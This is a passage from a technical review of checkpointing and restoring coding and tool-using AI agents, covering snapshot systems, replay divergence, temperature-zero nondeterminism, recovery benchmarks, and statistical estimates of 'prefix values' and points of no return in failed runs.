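Suppose a researcher restores the coding agent's files to the moment before a bulk edit but keeps the context from after it. The agent then reads that it has made an edit that is missing from the files. The AppWorld experiments described earlier showed that false reports of success like this one make agents fail more often.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restarts runs only between turns, because the model can request several tool calls in one turn and reads the results only after the last call. After some of the calls have run, the environment has already changed, but no model context matches its new state.

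Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, point out that when a crash interrupts an action, it may be unclear how much of the action took effect, as with the timed-out order described earlier. The error message can also mislead the model. When they made a sandbox run out of memory, the model attributed the failure to the software it was repairing and missed the real bug. Their system therefore returns to a checkpoint taken after a completed action.

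### What current systems save

SPROUT, Belayer and a third system, AgentRewind, all save the context together with the environment, but they save different parts of the environment:

| System | What it saves of the environment | When | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Changes to files in the working directory | Before each model output | Other files, running processes, remote services |
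| SPROUT | The whole disk of a virtual machine | After each turn | Memory, running processes, remote services |
| Belayer | A container's files and running processes | Between actions, if the expected benefit justifies the delay | Remote services, folders shared with the host machine |

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to rewind and to which checkpoint. They compared this with continuing without rewinding, with starting over after reading lessons from earlier attempts, and with a safety check before every action. On 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind had the highest success rate with both models tested. But a rewind doesn't remove packages that the agent installed outside the working directory, even though the restored context has no record of them.

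SPROUT avoids this by saving the whole disk, and it keeps the checkpoints small by storing only what changed in each turn. It doesn't save the contents of memory, because doing so after every turn would take too much space. Leaving memory out works only because SPROUT's program waits for every command to finish and forbids background processes. An agent that needs a database server to keep running between turns couldn't work under these rules.

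Claude Sonnet 5 solved 46.9% of DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, in a single attempt and 82.3% when SPROUT could return to earlier moments in failed attempts. The model also received feedback from the failed tests and planned the first step of each new branch. These successes show that many failed runs had passed through recoverable moments, but not that the runs were still recoverable when they ended.

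Belayer also captures running processes. Zhou and colleagues explain that simpler tools aren't enough because version control misses uncommitted files, a snapshot of the container's disk misses processes, and a process checkpoint misses the disk. Combining a disk snapshot with a process checkpoint works only if both come from the same instant, so Belayer freezes the container while the model writes its next output. Version control alone would be especially bad in the coding example, because going back to the last commit would itself erase the user's uncommitted work.

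None of these systems can restore a remote service, unsend a message or reverse what other users have done since. They also can't turn back the date outside the sandbox, so an approval that was valid at the original moment may have expired.

### When the outside world remembers

Restoring only the sandbox can create new mistakes. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to a supplier. Then it restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. The restored files show neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may request approval again or pay both suppliers.

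Their solution is to keep a record of authorizations outside the checkpoint, where the agent can't change it. From this record, a program computes every safe way to continue or proves that there is none. The record must also show which calls refer to the same action, because you can't tell from the text "approve purchase 42" alone whether a restored call repeats an old approval or needs a new one.

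In an MDP, the restored run is therefore in a new state. The files are the same as before, but one supplier already has an authorized payment, which a fingerprint of the sandbox would not show.

### Why a replay can diverge

Replay fails when a recorded action depends on something that has changed. A command that installs the latest version of a package may install a newer one the second time. A command that stops process 4312 fails if the process now has another number, and a command that opens a temporary file fails if the file has a new random name. A server that starts more slowly during replay may not be ready for the next command. A researcher can fix the random numbers and the clock inside the sandbox, but a live website may still return a different page.

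After the restored moment, the model runs live and becomes another source of variation. Its continuation can differ from the original even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Gonuguntla restored moments about 30% and 70% of the way through each run and continued with the same model at temperature zero. A 4-billion-parameter model departed from its original commands in 95.5% of the early restarts and 90.1% of the late ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 53.3% and 50.0%. The two models also had their weights compressed in different formats, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

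None of the 359 same-model restarts changed whether the task was solved. But these models solved at most 3% of the tasks, so this result is weak evidence about agents that often succeed.

### Variation at temperature zero

Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. The differences inside a language model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks. The model then generates all later tokens from a different text.

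Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified this cause in a September 2025 post, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. They argue that the main cause is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. An earlier common explanation was that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but they argue that a model's computation usually contains no step where that order matters.

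A fixed random seed doesn't solve the problem, because it controls how tokens are sampled, not how the server does its arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The variation also matters above temperature zero. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 shift significantly, while those near 0 or 1 barely change.

The lab's remedy, batch-invariant computation, makes the result for each request independent of the rest of the batch, but it is slow. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, then checks it and redoes parts where necessary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable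 output. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to control the shape of the computation, and its throughput is 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant computation.

Researchers who run their own models can therefore get repeatable output. They don't need it to estimate V^π, because estimating a probability takes several continuations that can turn out differently. But on an ordinary server, the policy π(a | c) also depends slightly on other people's requests, which aren't part of the environment or the context. Even at temperature zero, a single continuation is then only one of several that could have happened.

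### SecondChance

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored 129 moments right after an agent's error and let other agents continue from them. The errors came from 4,568 runs by ten open-weight models in three simulated environments: AppWorld, τ²-bench (where the agent serves a simulated customer) and BFCL (where it fulfills a series of scripted requests).

A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution, and a fixed procedure selected among them. An error qualified only if replaying its run restored the moment exactly and the program found no other unrepaired error at that point. An AI then scanned for doubtful cases, which the researchers reviewed one by one.

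Before each continuation, the program restores a fresh copy and compares it with the original record. Depending on the environment, it checks tool outputs, database values or state hashes, and the agent can act only if the checks pass. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer and writes new replies, because the new agent may ask different questions and the recorded replies might no longer make sense.

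Even an exact copy of the context can be unusable for another model. In 49 continuations, the serving software rejected the restored history or the model returned nothing. Twelve of these involved Llama-3.1-8B, whose message format doesn't allow several tool calls at once. Dokme and colleagues counted all 49 as failed recoveries.

Twelve models continued from these moments with four levels of help, producing 5,760 continuations. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In τ²-bench, it also had to tell the customer about the error, follow the service rules, achieve the customer's goal and make no false claims.

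| Help | Best model: error corrected | Best model: complete recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, ran only on τ²-bench and BFCL. Correcting the error often wasn't enough for a recovery. In τ²-bench, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of errors with a repair plan but never completed a recovery. In AppWorld, however, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the original task's test left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. A goal test that checks only the task would count these 40 as recoveries.

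The researchers also checked whether each error could be corrected before any agent tried. They carried out a working correction for 57 errors, proved from the environment's code that none exists for 15, and couldn't tell for the other 57. No agent corrected any of the 15, but agents did correct four of the unknown cases, so those four were correctable.

For 12 of the 57 errors with a known correction, every model failed at every level of help. Those repeated failures would have wrongly suggested that the errors couldn't be corrected. The labels cover only the error, however, and correcting it doesn't guarantee that the agent can still finish the task.

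The team checked 30 BFCL runs state by state to find when correction became impossible. They could identify the exact point in nine cases, and each time it was the erroneous action itself. In another 14, the error was still correctable at the end of the run. At least in this environment, errors often either became uncorrectable at once or stayed correctable to the end.

### Predicted and live outcomes

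Running agents live from restored moments is expensive, so researchers sometimes predict the outcomes instead. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares such predictions with live runs. The predictions come from a simulation with fixed outcome probabilities, which the paper calls "replay" although it doesn't re-execute recorded actions.

The comparison covered 48 situations, made by inserting four kinds of fault into 12 partly finished tasks. The possible responses were to retry, verify the result or replace the agent, which cost more. For each of four models, the team ran every response twice, subtracted costs, and compared the best responses with those in the simulation. For each model, the simulation and live runs agreed on a single best response in at most 2 of the 48 situations. The sets of best responses overlapped in 22 to 24 situations and had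 nothing in common in 24 or 25.

For two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, every live response succeeded, so the two cheaper responses were always best. The simulated results differed from the live ones wherever they favored a replacement. This mismatch shows how far invented transition probabilities can be from real ones, but it doesn't test how accurately replay rebuilds a moment.

Gonuguntla tested another shortcut, which predicts how a second model will do when it takes over a task partway through by looking up how it did when it worked on the task from the beginning. In five cases, either the shortcut predicted success or the live run succeeded, and the prediction was wrong in all five. This is a small sample, but always predicting failure would have been right in two of those cases.

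Xu and colleagues also warn against treating consistent results as a sign of successful recovery. On 12 failed computer tasks, separate runs of Luna agreed on the best responses 85.4% of the time, but those responses succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The runs agreed because all three responses failed and so tied.

### The moments that nobody can restore

Studies that restore past moments leave out the runs where restoration fails. In τ²-bench, SecondChance skipped 15 candidates because they didn't restore correctly and kept 38. Belayer assumes the agent can't write to anything outside its container. ReTrace's filters, described earlier, have a similar effect. The measured recovery rates therefore apply to agents whose actions have contained and mostly repeatable effects.

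A sandbox can still include actions that the agent can't undo. In SecondChance, 15 errors were uncorrectable because the agent had no operation that would reverse them, even though the researchers could restore the moment before each one. But a simulation contains only the irreversible actions that somebody built into it.

The agent itself can also be given the ability to restore earlier moments, as in AgentRewind. In the coding example, L would then no longer be a dead end, because an earlier checkpoint of the working directory contains the overwritten file. Rewinding wouldn't help if the agent had instead emailed the file's confidential contents to the wrong person. Such an agent's remaining dead ends mostly involve sent messages, payments and other people's systems, where researchers can't go back and try again either.

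## What do repeated restarts from a past moment measure?

Repeated restarts from a past moment measure how often one agent succeeds from there, given its history and remaining steps. This is V^π with the full history as the state. To estimate it, a researcher restores the moment many times, lets the agent continue each time, and calculates the fraction of runs that succeed. The method requires only a way to restore the moment exactly and a reliable test of the final result, so the researcher doesn't have to define labels or predicates, or estimate transition probabilities.

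### The value of a history

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call this quantity the prefix value. Let h_t be the task together with all actions and observations up to step t, B the step budget, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

V(h_t) = P(Y = 1 | h_t, π, B − t steps left).

Before the first step, V(h₀) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. After the last step, the value is the run's outcome. The values from start to finish form a curve, which ends at 0 if the run failed.

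The drop at step t is V(h_(t−1)) − V(h_t). In a failed run the drops add up to V(h₀), because the values in between cancel out. Dividing each drop by V(h₀) therefore gives each step's share of the loss. For example, suppose the coding agent makes the wrong diagnosis, re-reads the evidence, and then overwrites the user's file with a bulk edit:

| Step | Value afterward | Drop | Share of the loss |
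|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.612 | – | – |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.18 | 0.432 | 71% |
| Re-reading the evidence | 0.9 | −0.72 | −118% |
| Bulk edit | 0 | 0.9 | 147% |

The share of a good step is negative because it raises the value.

A drop compares an action with what this agent usually does, so a mistake the agent usually makes produces only a small drop. If the run instead goes from Start to W and fails after a patch, the wrong diagnosis accounts for 71% of the loss and the patch for only 29%, because the agent patches in W four times out of five anyway. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the step at fault differently, as the earliest one where replacing the agent's action with an oracle's ideal action turns the failure into a success. Correcting either the diagnosis or the patch would put the agent in R, where it succeeds 90% of the time, so this standard would usually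 put all the blame on the wrong diagnosis, which came first. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the method in *Who Broke the System?* has a language model reason about the log instead of running this test.

### Choosing and rebuilding the runs

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for Qwen3.6-27B working inside a simple coding program with a budget of 100 steps. They sampled 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and ran each task eight times. The agent succeeded in 68% of the runs, but most tasks had the same result every time. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none.

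The team took its failed runs from only 21 tasks, those with between two and six successes. If an agent never solves a task, the value is close to zero from the start and no step can lower it much. If it almost always solves a task, failed runs are rare and most continuations from them succeed unless they start late in the run. The curves therefore cover the 14% of tasks on which this agent's results were mixed.

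The team rebuilt each moment by replaying the recorded commands in a fresh sandbox. After every step, they checked that the output, return code, list of changed files and Git's record of the changes matched the original run. They used 26 rules, fixed in advance, to mask details such as timestamps and temporary paths, and excluded any run that still had a mismatch.

This worked for 70 of 94 runs, including 47 of the 64 failed runs chosen for curves. The 94 also included successful runs and spares. Most of the runs where it didn't work printed something that no rule could mask, such as a random token or a list in a different order. Some of those restored moments may have been equivalent to the originals, but the team excluded the runs rather than risk measuring the wrong history.

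### Do restored runs behave like uninterrupted ones?

Restarted runs can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and let a fixed program without a language model continue from them. The five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, so the copies all had the same tool failures, but not those of the original run. Saving that position removed every difference.

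A prefix value requires only the same probabilities, not the same random numbers. In this experiment the final outcome never changed, even when the path did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to state which kind of agreement their claim needs and to report how often restored runs agree in that way with uninterrupted ones, since comparing restored runs only with each other isn't enough.

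Shen and colleagues made one such comparison. For five runs, they started the agent from an empty history and compared its success rate with that of the task's original eight runs. They found no significant difference, but two samples of eight must differ by at least five successes to be significant at the usual 5% level. An empty history is also the only starting point with nothing to restore. The step-by-step comparison of outputs and files is better evidence that later moments were restored correctly.

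### Where to spend the continuations

Each continuation gives the agent the recorded messages with nothing added, the remaining steps and a new random seed. Running many of them after every step would cost too much, so the schedule concentrates on the places where the value seems to change:

1. Run eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the step before the last.
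2. Where neighboring points differ by at least 0.25, test the midpoint and keep halving the interval toward the larger drop. Do this for up to three intervals.
3. Raise both ends of the largest drop found this way to 32 continuations.
4. Go to the first point with no successes and raise it to 24 continuations. If its value is low enough to certify, search backward for the earliest step that also qualifies.
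5. Run at least 16 continuations just before and just after each step that a language model had labeled as the first mistake.

A curve took 331 continuations on average, spread over about 24 points. The fifth stage, which only tested the labels, used 55 of those continuations.

The early stages are noisy. When the value is near 0.5, the difference between two samples of eight has a standard error of 0.25, so many apparent drops are due to chance. To reduce the noise, the team fitted a curve that can only stay level or fall.

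The fit also removes real recoveries. Fitting the exact values in the table above with equal weights gives 0.612, 0.54, 0.54 and 0. The drop from the wrong diagnosis then appears to be 7 points instead of 43, and the recovery through re-reading disappears. In the real data, 33 of the 47 curves contained a rise of at least 0.25 between neighboring points, but only two of the rises were clearly larger than chance would explain. The fit therefore probably removed far more noise than recovery for this agent.

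### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if its largest drop makes up at least half the sum of all the drops in the fitted curve, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first code edit.

One cliff occurred while the agent was working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent had confirmed that the spacing between parts of a figure was wrong and was reading the right piece of code. Of 32 continuations from that point, 9 succeeded. At the next step, the agent decided the cause must lie in a different part of the library and searched the files for it. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong explanation, much as it does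 on entering W.

In an erosion from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent spent about twenty steps pursuing a wrong idea about which function caused the bug. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded. By step 28 the value was low enough to certify, and no single step accounted for most of the loss.

Locating the largest drop exactly is difficult even with hundreds of continuations. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full schedule found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Leaving out the third stage halved the computation, but the schedule then found the exact step only 16% of the time.

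The team also compared the curves with labels from four language models, which read each log and named the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 labels matched the step with the largest drop in estimated value. This is a strict test, because the measurement itself often misses that step. A more informative result is that the estimated value didn't fall at all at the labeled step for about two thirds of the labels. Samples of this size can miss a small drop but would usually reveal a large one.

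### What a certified point of no return means

Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step from which an upper confidence bound on the value stays at or below 0.15. They use the one-sided 95% Wilson bound. If all n continuations fail, this bound is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.645.

An exact alternative is the value at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

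| Continuations, all failed | Wilson bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 268 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 299 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

After eight failures in a row, the agent's true success rate could still be a quarter or more. After 16, the Wilson upper bound on that rate is just below the threshold of 0.15, but the exact upper bound is still above it. The study used 24 restarts, and if all of them fail, both bounds are below the threshold. A single success among the 24 would raise the Wilson bound to about 0.17, which is too high to certify.

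Certifying that a value is below 0.01 takes 268 consecutive failures by the Wilson bound, or 299 by the exact bound, so one such point would take almost as many continuations as a whole curve. Certifying that it is below 0.001 takes about 2,700 by the Wilson bound. Both bounds stay above zero after any finite number of failures, so running more continuations can never certify that the value is zero.

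A threshold of 0.15 doesn't separate a dead end from a situation this agent handles badly. When the coding agent is in W and its notes present the wrong diagnosis as established, its chance of success is 0.09. There is about a 10% chance that all 24 continuations fail, in which case the method certifies a point of no return. That certificate would be correct, because 0.09 is below 0.15, but L gets the same one, although V* is 1 in W and 0 in L.

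The schedule is also weaker than the definition because it certifies one point and searches backward from it, while the definition requires every later point to stay below the threshold. In 4 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came after the certified point of no return, which should be impossible if almost nothing was left to lose.

In one of these four runs, on the documentation tool Sphinx, the method certified step 76, but all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The original run failed because it reached the 100-step limit. In two others, the method certified step 0, before the agent had done anything. Yet the agent had solved each of these tasks in two of its eight ordinary runs, which is why the study included them. In addition, the confidence level applies only to a single point chosen in advance, but the schedule may try several until one qualifies, which raises the chance of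 a false certificate.

### Lost, or out of time?

An agent restarted from a later moment has fewer steps left, so a value can fall even when the agent does nothing wrong. Across all curves, 31% of continuations used up their remaining steps. The figure was 6% for continuations of runs in which the agent had originally submitted a solution and 62% for continuations of runs that had originally reached the limit.

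As a control, the team repeated the first stage on ten runs with the full 100 steps available from every point. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier location in six runs and moved later in the other four, twice to the last step. Some late drops therefore reflect the shrinking budget rather than a bad decision. The quantity measured with only the remaining steps is still the right one for deciding whether to let the agent continue, because the agent can't get back the steps it has used, but it can mislead someone looking for the mistake.

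The problem was much worse for a second agent, which used the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B. It solved 34% of its runs and had mixed results on 44 tasks, from which the team built 60 curves using 345 continuations each. The curves looked similar to the first agent's, with 20 cliffs and 40 erosions, and the largest drop typically came 27% of the way through. But 58% of the continuations ran out of steps, and with the full budget the largest drop came later in all ten control runs. For this agent, a low value mostly means that it works too slowly to finish. In nine of the 60 runs, the largest drop came at the last step, when the agent submitted its work or reached the step limit.

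### What starting over gained

If a run is going badly after t steps, the agent can discard it and start afresh with the remaining B − t steps. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run's chance of success exceeds the prefix value by at least 0.10. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the steps the judges labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges also found "mistakes" in successful runs.

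The calculation assumes that nobody restarts a run that would have succeeded, and it relies on success rates from only eight runs per task, so the team carried out real restarts. Thirty of the 47 runs had a restart point. Eight fresh runs for each gave a success rate of 39%, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing.

The average combines two different groups of runs. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0. Continuing from an empty history is the same as starting afresh, so any difference between the two there could only come from chance variation between samples. Fresh runs succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. At the other 17 restart points, the agent had already taken some steps. In this group, fresh runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing, which is a larger advantage than the average suggests.

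The restarts also provide good evidence that a point of no return needn't be a dead end. In a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the estimated value was 0 after step 19, and the method certified that step as a point of no return. Fresh runs given only the remaining 81 steps solved the task seven times out of eight. The original agent hadn't edited the repository yet, so an agent that ignored its history and started over at step 19 would have been in nearly the same position as the fresh runs.

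In 23 of the 47 runs, the certified point of no return came this early, before the agent's first edit to the repository. Whatever those agents had lost by then was mainly in their context and in the steps they had used.

### Does recoverability fall with depth?

Running 331 continuations to produce a curve makes sense for research but not for deciding whether to restart one run, since a few fresh attempts would take far less compute. A practical system needs a signal that takes less compute to obtain, and the simplest candidate is how far the run has progressed.

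Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, ran eight continuations from each of 6,346 positions in 636 failed attempts. They called a position recoverable if at least one continuation succeeded. Average recoverability fell with relative depth in the attempt (rank correlation −0.79).

That figure describes averages, and depth is a poor predictor of whether any single position is recoverable. If we pick one recoverable and one unrecoverable position at random, depth alone ranks them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are also noisy. A position with a value of 0.09 would be labeled recoverable in 53% of trials and unrecoverable in the rest.

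The setting is also much simpler than a coding agent's. Most of the paper's analyses use a model with half a billion parameters that solves school mathematics problems. The model only writes text, so the text so far is the complete state, and a restart doesn't require restoring a machine. The model also can't do irreversible damage, such as overwriting a file, so the decline must come from reasoning that it fails to correct.

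Anyone who studies only failed runs will see some decline in recoverability with depth, even if late steps are no more harmful than early ones. The value before a step is the average of the values that can follow it, so the average value over all runs stays constant from beginning to end. Failed runs all finish at 0 and successful ones at 1, so the average over failed runs alone falls.

This hardly matters for Guo and colleagues, who use depth only to choose where to branch during training. Their method favors late positions that still seem recoverable, because ordinary attempts rarely reach them. Running eight continuations from one position in each failed attempt gave better results than running four from each of two positions.

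### Predicting failure from inside the model

Another signal that takes little compute comes from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these states to predict whether a run would fail. They tested three small models in TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, and WebShop, a simulated shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment.

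On the same scale, the classifiers for two of the models in TextCraft scored 86% and 81% after a single round of interaction. In WebShop, the signal sometimes took longer to appear. The score for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 59% after the first round to 90% after the third, and the score for Llama-3.2-3B was near chance at first. Features of the agent's visible behavior, such as error messages and output length, did consistently worse. A rule that stopped the least promising runs, designed to keep 90% of the successful ones, saved up to 60% of the generated tokens.

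The experiment didn't test whether the stopped runs were beyond rescue, though the title and the savings suggest they were. Nobody restarted an agent from the states that the classifier flagged. Each run has only one recorded outcome, and because runs in W usually fail and runs in L always do, a single failure doesn't show which of the two a run was in.

The classifier may also detect tasks that are hard for the agent. On the 28 coding tasks that Qwen3.6-27B never solved, failure could be predicted before the first step, and so before any mistake. A rule designed to keep 90% of successful runs also allows up to 10% of them to be stopped, although each was recoverable by definition.

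Guaranteeing such a rule takes many runs, for the same reason that certifying a prefix value does. Ruan and colleagues need 299 successful runs, none of them falsely stopped, to certify with 95% confidence that the rule keeps at least 99% of successful runs. The calculation is the same as for the exact bound of 0.01 in the table above.

### One agent, one budget, one history

A prefix value describes only one situation, so it avoids the problem of merging situations that differ, but it gives no information about other situations. Three failed runs of the same SymPy task by the same agent had certified points of no return at steps 4, 31 and 52. None of these numbers would help someone decide what to do at step 20 of a fourth run. Even for the same run, a new model, prompt, sampling setting or step limit would require new continuations.

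As with any estimate of V^π, successes after a restart give a lower bound on V*, but failures don't give an upper bound. Running several agents from the same moment, as SecondChance did, can raise the lower bound but still can't provide an upper one.

The Matplotlib run shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Of the 32 continuations started before the harmful step, 9 succeeded, which implies with 95% confidence that V* was at least 0.17 there. The agent then ran a search that changed nothing in the code. A policy that ignored the result would have had the same options as before, with one fewer step left, so V* can hardly have fallen. But all 32 continuations started after the search failed, which puts this agent's own value below 0.08.
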